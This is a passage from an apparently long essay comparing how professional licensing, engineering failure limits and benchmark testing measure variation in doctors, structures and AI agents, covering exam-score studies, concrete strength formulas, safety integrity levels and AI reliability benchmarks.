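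How much the remaining confounding matters depends on what the score is used for. A hospital can use scores to hire good doctors without knowing whether high scorers do better because of what they know or because of where they trained. But an authority considering a higher pass mark needs to know which it is, because raising the mark won't improve anyone's residency training.

Gray's second study counted deaths in the two years before the doctors took the assessment, which Sensible Medicine calls the most glaring problem. Taking the test could not have helped patients treated before it, so the study is no evidence that ABIM's program makes doctors better. Sensible Medicine rightly says that showing that would take a randomized trial. But a test can measure knowledge that a doctor has had for years, so a study of whether scores distinguish better doctors from worse ones can use patients treated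 before or after the test. In Gray's first study and the Pennsylvania study, doctors took most or all of the exams before treating the patients studied.

Selection is a bigger problem for the second study. Its doctors had chosen this assessment over the traditional exam, and the researchers excluded more doctors than they included.

Defenders of the exams also have a point about selection. The data exclude people who never passed, because they don't become licensed doctors, and Abulela and colleagues argue that the measured link therefore understates the true one. How much depends on the shape of the relationship. Suppose that an exam permanently excludes the lowest tenth of candidates and that the relationship is a straight line. The remaining scores are less spread out, so the measured effect per standard deviation is about a sixth too small, and a true effect of 7% would look like 6%.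 If there is a floor, and the excluded candidates would have been far more dangerous than a straight line predicts, then the exam prevents much more harm than any study of licensed doctors can show.

That is a good argument for having an exam, but it is irrelevant to how well scores distinguish among the people who pass. The researchers were right to leave out everyone else when studying that question.

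Higher scores probably go with slightly fewer deaths, though the exact size of the difference is much less certain. The link remains when doctors are compared within hospitals. A difference of 0.4 percentage points, which Sensible Medicine dismisses as pure noise, can be real in a large group of patients, and Gray's first study found something similar with a separate exam.

### How much doctors differ

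Exam scores aside, some doctors may have far higher patient mortality than others. Abulela and colleagues analyzed data on 150,907 of the Pennsylvania patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. They estimated that differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals for 12%.

The calculation behind those percentages makes the differences among doctors and hospitals look smaller than they are. The model adjusts the log-odds of death (the natural logarithm of the odds) up or down for each doctor and each hospital. The variance of these adjustments was 0.19 for doctors and 0.48 for hospitals. For a yes-or-no outcome, statisticians conventionally count the variance between individual patients as π²/3, or about 3.29. The doctors' share of the total is then 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48 + 3.29), or 4.8%. Most of the total comes from variation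 in whether individual patients live or die, and this would be true even if some doctors were much worse than others.

The table shows the size of these differences in terms of deaths. It starts from the average mortality of 2.7% and shows how mortality changes when a hospital, a doctor or a doctor's USMLE score is one standard deviation better or worse than average. The variances and the score effect come from Abulela and colleagues' final model.

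| | Standard deviation in log-odds | Mortality if better | Mortality if worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.69 | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Doctor | 0.45 | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Doctor's USMLE score | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.8% |

So 5% of the variation is compatible with more than twice as many patients dying under one ordinary doctor as under another. This probably overstates the differences in skill. The model's adjustment for each doctor also includes the effect of anything that the doctor's patients have in common and the model leaves out, such as an arrangement that sends the frailest patients to one colleague. However, the model included the patients' age, diagnoses and other illnesses, and adding them did not reduce the variance between doctors.

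Exam scores account for very little of the variation between doctors. The score's coefficient is −0.06, so a score one standard deviation higher goes with log-odds that are 0.06 lower. If the score has a variance of 1, it contributes a variance of 0.06², or 0.0036, which is 1.8% of the variance between doctors in the same model (0.20). Consistent with this, the variance between doctors was 0.19 both before and after the researchers added the score to the model.

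The 2% rests on several assumptions:

- The effect of the score is a straight line. If there is a floor, one coefficient describes the relationship badly.
- The score has a standard deviation of 1. It is an average of three standardized scores, which would normally make its standard deviation a bit smaller and the 2% an overestimate.
- The 0.20 reflects real differences between doctors. If half of it comes from differences in their patients, the score's share doubles to about 4%.
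- The coefficient is accurate. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.12, which gives anything from almost nothing to 7%.

A share of 1.8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 between a doctor's score and the doctor's effect on mortality. If both follow bell curves and someone picks two of these doctors at random, the one with the higher score will be better about 54% of the time, or 58% at the upper end of the confidence interval. A patient who chose between two doctors by their USMLE scores would do only a little better than by tossing a coin, even though a difference of 1.5 deaths per 1,000 adds up to many lives across a country.

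A doctor's actual results don't reliably show how good the doctor is either. The average doctor in these data had 87 patients and 2.3 deaths over three years. By chance alone, a doctor of average quality has about a one in five chance of four or more deaths, while a doctor one standard deviation worse has a slightly less than one in two chance. Investigating every doctor with four or more deaths would therefore catch many average doctors and miss more than half of those one standard deviation worse.

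Some differences among doctors with the same licence have nothing to do with what they knew when they took the exam. The news site Cardiovascular Business reports that in a study led by James Goodwin of the University of Texas, 10.5% of patients of first-year hospitalists died within 30 days, compared with 9.97% of patients of second-year hospitalists. The difference is about 5 deaths per 1,000 patients, at least as large as the gap between patients of doctors in the top and bottom quarters on ABIM's exams. There was no clear further improvement after the second year. Goodwin acknowledged that there could be explanations other than inexperience.

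### Surgeons and hospitals

Differences among doctors should be easier to see in surgery, where one person does most of the decisive work. *Variation in Surgeon Proficiency Scores and Association With Digit Replantation Outcomes* (Yoon, Kane and colleagues, 2021) covers 11 surgeons at one American university hospital who reattached or restored blood flow to severed fingers. All 11 had completed fellowships in hand surgery or microsurgery. In the second half of each surgeon's cases, the share of fingers that survived ranged from 20% for one surgeon to 90.5% for another.

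These rates come from small samples, with 2 successes in 10 for the lowest and 19 in 21 for the highest. If all 11 surgeons had the same true success rate of 65%, chance alone would have given their results a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 23 points, so chance could explain more than half of the variance. Chance probably played an even larger part because some patients lost several fingers at once, and those fingers tend to survive or fail together.

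It can't explain everything, though. Yoon and colleagues calculated a proficiency score from the first half of each surgeon's cases, adding more for successes in difficult cases and subtracting more for failures in easy ones. The score correlated at 0.70 with success rates in the second half. The difficulty of the case explained 26% of the difference between success and failure, the surgeon's proficiency 17%, and the number of operations the surgeon had done 12%. Surgeons with more years in practice failed more often. All the surgeons worked in the same hospital, so the hospital can't be the reason for the differences between them.

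Other researchers have asked experts to grade videos of surgeons at work. Yoon and colleagues report that in one such study, by Stulberg and colleagues, technical skill accounted for 26% of the variation in complications after operations to remove part of the colon.

*Variation in outcomes after metabolic bariatric surgery* (Bruinsma, Nienhuijs and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study from the Netherlands, found that the hospital mattered more than the surgeon. It analysed weight-loss operations on 30,610 patients by 144 surgeons in 19 hospitals. Its model attributed the variation it could explain to patients, surgeons and hospitals. The hospitals' share ranged from 60% for repeat operations to 90% for long stays, and the surgeons' share ranged from 3% for long stays to 28% for repeat operations.

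The Dutch 28% is a share of only the small part of the variation that the model explained, so it is not directly comparable with Stulberg's 26%. Surgeons accounted for 1.5% of all the variation in repeat operations, and hospitals for 3.2%. By the same conversion used for the Pennsylvania figures, a surgeon one standard deviation worse than average has about 26% higher odds of having to operate again, and a hospital one standard deviation worse has about 39% higher odds. The surgeon still makes a noticeable difference, but a much smaller one than the difference between the best and worst finger surgeons.

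The type of operation probably explains part of this. Reattaching a finger is rare and difficult, and the surgeons in Michigan averaged 21 cases each over two decades. Dutch guidelines, by contrast, require every hospital that offers weight-loss surgery to have at least two dedicated surgeons and perform at least 200 such operations a year. Bruinsma and colleagues think these requirements may be why surgeons differed less than hospitals did. They also warn that their method could miss traits that matter but are spread evenly among hospitals. Hospitals outweighed surgeons most in length of stay, which depends heavily on discharge rules and aftercare that no individual surgeon sets.

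Hospitals differ in other kinds of surgery too. *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality* (2025) compared patients at the 20 Pennsylvania hospitals that performed the most operations with similar patients at well-resourced hospitals around the United States. Mortality was clearly higher at five of the 20. One or two of 20 comparisons can look bad by chance, but mortality was still clearly higher at three hospitals after a strict correction for this.

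### Doctors with many complaints

Malpractice claims seem to be the clearest sign that a few doctors do a large share of the harm. According to the review *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* (2023), a small proportion of practitioners accounts for up to half of all claims.

A concentration of complaints among a few doctors does not by itself show that those doctors are riskier. In the Canadian study, 17% of the doctors accounted for all the upheld complaints, but there were only 696 complaints for 3,424 doctors, so most doctors were bound to have none. If the complaints had fallen at random, about 18% of doctors would have had at least one, nearly the same share. To show that some doctors are riskier, researchers have to find that the same people keep attracting claims, or that something known beforehand, like an exam score, predicts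 who will. Tamblyn and colleagues found evidence of the second kind, a link between communication scores and complaints. Specialty also matters, because patients sue surgeons for reasons that rarely arise in dermatology.

### Whether the premise holds for medicine

The second premise of the argument was that hidden differences among licensed professionals are large and do harm. Doctors differ even when they work in the same hospital and treat similar patients. Comparing doctors within hospitals, Gray found a difference of about 3 or 4 deaths per 1,000 patients between high and low scorers. Because scores capture so little of how doctors differ, the full differences are probably larger, and in difficult surgery they can be very large. For routine hospital care and standardized operations, the hospital seems to matter more than the doctor, and some of the apparent variation among doctors comes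 from chance or differences in their patients.

The premise therefore holds in medicine, but the pass mark is only a small part of the reason. Even if the USMLE published every doctor's exact scores, patients would still be unable to tell most of the better doctors from the worse ones, because the exam measures so little of what makes them differ. Patients' protection from a weak doctor comes mostly from others: the colleague who takes over at night, the specialist who gives a second opinion, and the hospital that decides who may do which operation. The Dutch minimum of 200 weight-loss operations a year likewise applies to the hospital, not the individual surgeon.

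## Engineering: exams for engineers and failure limits for what they build

Engineers, like doctors, take licensing exams. But most of the rules that keep a bridge or an aircraft safe apply to the bridge or aircraft itself, and many limit how its strength may vary or how often it may fail.

### How an American engineer gets a licence

In the United States, state boards license engineers, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) runs the exams. Students usually take the first exam, Fundamentals of Engineering (FE), around the time they graduate. After about four years of work, normally under a licensed engineer, they take the second, Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE). Those who pass both and meet their board's other requirements can seal plans. According to NCEES, an engineer who seals a plan takes responsibility for its accuracy and completeness.

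NCEES's *Squared* (2026) counts 57,902 FE candidates and 29,838 PE candidates in the year to September 2025. Each specialty has its own PE exam. In the exams with more than 1,000 first-time candidates, pass rates ranged from 58% to 77% for first-time candidates and from 40% to 55% for repeat candidates. NCEES reports results only as pass or fail and doesn't publish the pass mark. As with Step 1, only candidates who fail learn which subjects they were weak in.

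Some states license structural engineers separately. The licensing exam has sections on vertical loads and on lateral loads such as wind and earthquakes. It is conjunctive, meaning candidates must pass every section they take for the licence. The hardest section, on vertical loads in buildings, had a first-time pass rate of 13%.

Much engineering needs no licence. Many states let a manufacturer's employees design its products without one, under the "industrial exemption". Other exemptions cover utilities and government staff, and the National Society of Professional Engineers says that 53 states and territories allow some exemption. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) reports that in 2012 only 31% of civil engineers had a licence, as did 9% each of electrical and industrial engineers.

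### Evidence for the exams

NCEES validates its exams mainly by asking engineers what they do. It surveys the members of a specialty every six to eight years, and their answers determine what the next version of the exam covers. For the civil exam, it asked what a licensed engineer with four to six years of experience must do and know to protect the public. NCEES's *Survey of the Practice of Industrial and Systems Engineering* (2026) asks licensed engineers to make similar judgements about their own field.

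These surveys are good evidence that the exams cover relevant topics, but not that people with higher scores design safer things. An exam could cover the right material and still not predict how safe a candidate's designs will be, for instance because weak candidates catch up at work or because colleagues find their mistakes. Lawson (2007), in *Reliability and Validity of FE Exam Scores for Assessment of Individual Competence*, concluded that FE scores are probably valid indicators of an individual's minimal technical competence, but that nobody should judge engineering schools by their pass rates. This doesn't show how the candidates' designs later performed.

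There seems to be no engineering counterpart to the Pennsylvania study, which linked doctors' exam scores to their patients' deaths. Hur and colleagues produced some of the data such a study would need when they scored how strict each state's licensing rules were. The 2009 scores ranged from 1 in Virginia to 9 in states such as Texas and Pennsylvania. The researchers used the scores to study wages and working hours, and found that strictness had little effect on either. Nobody appears to have compared the scores with collapses or injuries.

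The closest thing to a study of harm comes from Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), which licenses the province's engineers. Ontario lets unlicensed people do engineering work on the machinery their employer uses to make products. The province planned to end this exception in 2013 and then postponed the change indefinitely. PEO reviewed injury statistics and court prosecutions to build a case for ending the exception. Its *Repeal of Industrial Exception Data Gathering and Analysis Project* (2019) reports one serious workplace injury from unlicensed engineering work, plus serious injuries and deaths from unlicensed work that the exception didn't strictly cover.

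PEO found only one injury, even though it was looking for such cases and wanted to find them. More importantly, it gives no comparable injury rate for licensed engineers, so its search can't show that licences prevent injuries. Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* has the same weakness. It lists disasters at organisations that were exempt from putting licensed engineers in charge, including the Challenger explosion and the Deepwater Horizon spill. But if most engineers in an industry are unlicensed, most of its disasters will involve unlicensed engineers, whether or not licences improve safety.

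Better studies would be hard to do. The Pennsylvania researchers had about 5,300 deaths to analyse. If one structural design in 10,000 eventually led to a collapse, researchers would need 53 million designs to see as many collapses. Many people also work on each design, and contractors and inspectors can introduce or catch mistakes after the engineers have finished. Because of the exemptions, unlicensed engineers mostly do different work from licensed ones, so a difference in their accident rates might come from the work rather than the licensing.

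### Two remedies for one accident

In September 2018, gas explosions and fires struck the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts. According to ENR, a construction magazine, crews had taken an old cast-iron gas main out of use without moving the pressure-sensing lines to its plastic replacement. As pressure fell in the old main, the regulators fed more and more gas into the new one. The gas company's field engineer had no licence, and neither state law nor company policy required a licensed engineer to review the plans.

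The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), which investigates such accidents, asked 31 states to stop exempting gas projects from approval by a licensed engineer. It also asked the federal pipeline regulator to require that protection against excess pressure keep working despite any single operator error or equipment failure.

A licensed reviewer might have noticed the sensing lines. The second remedy would help even if every reviewer missed them and the exam predicted nothing. NSPE campaigns against the exemptions but concedes that licensing every engineer would not prevent every failure.

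### Characteristic strength and the reliability index

The strength of concrete varies from batch to batch, even when the recipe is the same. Structural engineers therefore often describe a material by its characteristic strength, the value that only 5% of samples fall below. If strengths follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the characteristic strength is *m* − 1.645*s*.

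Two concretes can both average 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi) but have standard deviations of 350 psi and 750 psi. Their characteristic strengths are then about 4,420 psi and 3,770 psi, so a designer who needs a characteristic strength of 4,000 psi can use only the first. The 4,000 psi requirement is still a pass mark, but it applies to a point in the lower tail of the strength distribution.

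Loads vary too, and Eurocode EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, accounts for variation in both load and strength with a reliability index, β. The safety margin is the strength of a structure minus the load on it, and β is the average margin divided by the margin's standard deviation. If the margin follows a bell curve, β determines the probability that the load exceeds the strength.

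Suppose a beam has an average strength of 100 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 6, and the heaviest load on it averages 60 with a standard deviation of 8. The average margin is 40. If strength and load are independent, the margin's standard deviation is √(6² + 8²), or 10, so β is 4 and the beam has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing. If the beam's strength had the same average but a standard deviation of 15, the margin's standard deviation would be 17, β would drop to 2.35, and the chance of failure would rise to about 1 in 107. The average strength would have to rise to 128 to bring β back to 4.

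The 2002 edition of EN 1990 recommends a β of at least 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings such as homes and offices, which implies a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The minimum is 4.3, or slightly less than 1 in 100,000, for structures such as grandstands, where a collapse could kill many people. It is 3.3, or about 1 in 2,000, for farm buildings that people rarely enter. Most designers never calculate β, because they apply standard safety factors that the code's writers chose with these targets in mind.

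These probabilities are calculated from assumed distribution shapes, not from counts of actual collapses. EN 1990 cautions that β may not match how often structures fail, because real failures depend heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out. Engineers rely on licences, independent design checks and site inspections to catch those errors, so a low calculated failure probability does not justify dropping the requirements for the people doing the work.

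### A higher average for more variable concrete

The American Concrete Institute (ACI) publishes a formula that requires suppliers with more variable concrete to aim for a higher average strength. Its building code accepts concrete if every average of three consecutive strength tests reaches the specified strength and no single test falls more than 500 psi below it (or more than 10% below it, for specified strengths above 5,000 psi). A supplier whose average was exactly the specified strength would repeatedly fail the first requirement, so it has to aim higher.

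Snell, Obla and Carino (2024), in *Excessive Overdesign of Concrete Mixtures for Strength*, explain how much higher. For a specified strength *f* of up to 5,000 psi and a standard deviation *s* based on at least 30 tests, the average must reach the larger of:

- *f* + 1.34*s*
- *f* + 2.33*s* − 500

The purpose is to keep the chance of missing the code's requirements to no more than 1 in 100. On a bell curve, 1% of results lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which explains the second line. The average of three independent tests varies less than a single test, by a factor of √3, and 2.33 divided by √3 is about 1.34.

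The table applies the formula to two suppliers who must both provide 4,000 psi concrete.

| | Steady supplier | Variable supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 350 psi | 750 psi |
| *f* + 1.34*s* | 4,469 psi | 5,005 psi |
| *f* + 2.33*s* − 500 | 4,316 psi | 5,248 psi |
| Required average | 4,469 psi | 5,248 psi |
| Tests below 4,000 psi | 9% | 5% |
| Tests below 3,500 psi | 0.3% | 1% |

The variable supplier needs an average almost 780 psi higher. Snell and colleagues estimate that each extra 100 psi adds about 2% to the carbon emissions from making the concrete, so making this supplier's concrete would emit roughly 16% more carbon. Even with the higher average, more than three times as many of its tests fall below 3,500 psi as the other supplier's, though fewer fall below 4,000.

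The formula used to be in ACI's building code, ACI 318. ACI's *Transition Key* shows that the code's 2014 edition replaced the symbol for required average strength with a reference to ACI 301, a specification for construction work. The formula is now in the 2020 edition of ACI 301, while the acceptance requirements remain in the code. NRMCA, the ready-mixed concrete industry's association, expected a new edition of ACI 301 in late 2026.

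A supplier with less test data on its concrete must also aim higher. If it has fewer than 30 test results, it must multiply its standard deviation by a correction factor. If it has no records, it must aim 1,200 psi above a specified 4,000 psi, nearly the same margin as the variable supplier in the table. An authority could likewise require a higher score from AI developers who haven't measured how much their results vary.

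In practice, many suppliers far exceed the requirement. Snell and colleagues describe concrete that averages over 7,000 psi when the specification required 4,000. One reason is that some designers ask for more cement than the code requires. Suppliers also add cement to protect themselves against low test results. Inspectors often leave sample cylinders in the heat or in freezing weather, which can reduce their measured strength by about 20%. Even if only 1 in 100 results is low, a company with thousands of tests a year can expect dozens of them, and each may lead to an expensive investigation.

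Those investigations can end without demolition. Engineers can drill three cores from the suspect concrete, which passes if the cores average at least 85% of the specified strength and none is below 75%. Snell and colleagues advise designers to judge first whether the concrete is really weak, since some low results are inevitable.

### One failure in a billion hours

Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The limit applies separately to each way in which an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, such as losing all flight controls. Regulators derived it from past accident rates. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible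 catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them, giving each a limit of one per billion hours.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test programme could demonstrate such a rate directly. Designers instead list everything that could go wrong and trace each catastrophe back to the combinations of faults that would cause it. They use tests and service records to estimate how often each fault occurs, then combine the estimates to argue that the design meets the limit.

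Suppose either of two computers can control an aircraft, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if 1% of failures come from a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared power supply, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

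These arguments can fail when one of their assumptions is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS could push the nose down based on a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the pilots were unable to save the aircraft, and 346 people died.

The standard IEC 61508 takes a similar approach to electronic safety systems in factories and other industrial sites. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one set of failure limits for equipment that rarely has to act, like an emergency shut-off valve, and another for equipment that acts often or continuously.

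| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

(Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as below 10⁻⁵, but that is the bottom of the band for rarely used equipment.)

The required level depends on how much the equipment must reduce the risk. Suppose the ordinary controls of a gas network let pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the operator will accept an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. A separate shut-off valve may then fail at most 1 in 2,000 times when needed, which is SIL 3. Suppose records from many such valves show that each sticks about once in 1,000 years, and staff test the valve every year. A stuck valve will then go unnoticed for six months on average,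 so the valve will be out of action for half a year in every 1,000, or 1 part in 2,000, which just meets the limit. If staff tested it only every two years, it would be too unreliable.

Valves stick because of wear or dirt, at a fairly stable rate. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming error causes the same failure in every copy whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. For this reason, neither IEC 61508 nor DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, requires developers to demonstrate a failure rate for software by itself. Developers must instead work carefully, with written requirements, independent reviews and tests that exercise the code, and must do more of this where a failure would be worse. These methods have a good record in aviation, but nobody can calculate the failure rate they achieve.

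### Which model suits AI

A licence works partly because engineers are responsible for the plans they seal and can lose the licence, and perhaps a career, over a bad one. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose. The four years of supervised work are easier to copy for AI, and Utah's staged physician checks on AI prescriptions already do something similar.

Since people build AI systems, the methods for judging products seem the more natural choice. AI models are also easier to test in one respect, because a tester can run one thousands of times without damaging it, while laboratories have to crush a concrete cylinder to measure its strength. But engineers can rely on conditions that AI developers mostly lack.

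Engineers know how their materials fail. They know that extra water weakens concrete, and that concrete's strength usually follows something close to a bell curve, so they can forecast rare results from 30 ordinary tests. System B in the earlier example had a mean success rate of 95%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across case types. Its success rate was 50% on 10% of case types, but a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 1% of case types below 60%. A formula like ACI's would therefore underestimate the danger, and there is no established theory of how AI models fail that would supply a better curve.

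Engineers' materials also stay the same or change in ways engineers understand. Snell and colleagues complain that once a project has approved a concrete mix, suppliers struggle to get permission to alter it. Florida's transportation department lets suppliers vary the cement content by 6.5% without a new application, because small changes have small and predictable effects. A developer may replace an AI model several times a year, and nobody knows how small a change must be for the old test results to remain valid.

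The other problem is specifying the loads. Building codes use long weather records to set the wind and snow that a roof must withstand, but no comparable code covers what people will ask a general-purpose AI model, and some users deliberately look for requests that make it fail. A narrow scope helps a great deal, because a system that only renews existing prescriptions for listed medicines has something fairly close to an agreed load.

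Redundancy also transfers badly to AI systems. Two copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so they can fail together, like two flight computers connected to one power supply.

The more promising lesson from engineering is to put a simple safeguard around a complicated system. The shut-off valve protects the gas network whatever the ordinary controls do. Similarly, a few lines of ordinary software could block any prescription above a maximum dose, or any acne drug that is unsafe in pregnancy if the patient's record shows she is pregnant. Engineers could analyse and test such a check separately from the AI. It would not catch a plausible but wrong diagnosis, because no simple rule can recognise one.

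## How AI systems vary, and how this differs from variation among people

Doctors have different strengths and weaknesses, and the main concern with them is variation between individuals. A hospital that installs an AI model on 50 computers, however, gets 50 copies of the same model, with almost no variation between them. Most of an AI system's variation is within the one system.

| What changes | Example in an AI system | Nearest equivalent in a doctor |
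|---|---|---|
| Case type | It answers written questions well but misreads scans | She is good with chest pain and poor with headaches |
| Wording | Its advice changes if the patient writes "tummy" instead of "abdomen" | She misunderstands an unusual description |
| Run | It gets the same request right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday | She makes a slip at the end of a long shift |
| Users | Physicians get good answers from it and patients get poor ones | She communicates badly with some patients |
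| Version | An update makes it guess more often | She gains experience or falls out of date |

Doctors vary in all these ways too, but a doctor's weakness in one kind of case affects only her own patients, while a model's affects everyone who uses it for that kind of case.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues measured several kinds of variation. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its airline tasks include changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

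Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied, for reasons such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

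From all this the team calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way; whether the agent takes the same kinds of action; whether it takes them in the same order; how much its costs vary |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail; when data formats change; when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, or whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time; discrimination, or whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures; the Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and result |
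| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how bad the violations are |

The first measure, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that solves the same eight tasks out of ten in every run therefore scores 1, while an agent that solves every task in four runs out of five scores 0.36, although both are 80% accurate.

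Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, and less than accuracy did. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration did get noticeably better in newer models, and the newest ones break far fewer rules. When agents broke a rule on τ-bench, they most often charged or refunded the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare.

Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone only reworded the request.

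Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. Without discrimination, even a well-calibrated model can't warn users about likely failures. A model that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

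The flat trend in consistency is less alarming than it looks, because an agent that fails a task in all five runs also scores 1. If a new model solves a task in three runs out of five and its predecessor never solved it, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, even though the new model is more useful. This may also partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem.

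Their safety score can rank an agent with rare but severe violations above one with more frequent but minor violations, because it multiplies the chance of a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits one of the most severe violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, while an agent that commits a minor one in 10% of tasks scores 0.975. Most people would rather have the second agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic.

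Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and one has only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged safety and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

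### Whether better models make the problem go away

While AI models still make mistakes, accuracy alone doesn't show whether their failures are predictable, so reliability needs to be measured separately. A critic could object that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that is always right is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. But they say today's models are nowhere near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect the gap to last because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

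The reply works well for general agents, but an authorization often covers a fixed job, such as renewing prescriptions, which doesn't get harder as models improve. For fixed jobs the critic has a point, because a high average limits how bad a weak spot can be. Suppose one type of case makes up 1% of all cases. A system that fails in 5% of cases overall could fail every time in that type. A system that fails in only 0.1% of cases overall could fail in at most 10% of that type, because that would account for all its failures. A high average still doesn't rule out complete failure in rarer types. A system that is right 99.9% of the time could be wrong about every patient with a condition that one patient in a thousand has.

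Rabanser and colleagues also concede that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, shouldn't produce the same ideas every time. They argue that the required reliability should depend on whether a person checks the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant if someone checks its work, but unacceptable if no one does.

### High exam scores and altered questions

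AI models now score very high on medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. They scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, and the differences between them were not significant. Three of the four did significantly worse on questions with images. In *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, three older models scored 93% to 96% on 200 German questions, far above medical students, but two of them did worse on longer questions.

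Models don't always have the weaknesses one might expect, such as doing worse outside English. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 also performed well in German and French, as long as the instructions were in the same language as the question. English instructions seemed to cause more reasoning errors, though the sample was too small for a statistical test.

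Altered questions reveal larger differences. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The table shows three of the models.

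| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

The usual pass mark for these questions is about 60%, so all three models would pass the original test easily, but Llama would fail the altered one.

Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models partly match familiar patterns instead of reasoning through each case. Another possible explanation is that the alteration makes a question harder for anyone, because a candidate can no longer recognise the right answer and has to rule out all the others. People who are used to exams may also have learned that "none of the others" is seldom correct. Bedi and colleagues didn't test any people, so their results can't show how much of the drop is specific to AI. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering,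 lost the least, which suggests that newer models of this kind may lose even less.

Exam questions also don't measure how bad a model's worst answer to a patient might be. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. One of its measures, worst-at-*k*, takes *k* answers to the same conversation and keeps only the lowest score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance falls by a third in the worst case, although the best models had doubled their average scores within a year.

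Moderate variation can produce a fall of that size. Suppose the scores of a model's answers to the same conversation follow a bell curve with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. The worst of 16 answers will then score about 42 on average. A patient who asks once will usually get an answer that scores near 60, but a service that answers millions of people will produce many answers that score 42 or lower.

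### The same models with ordinary users

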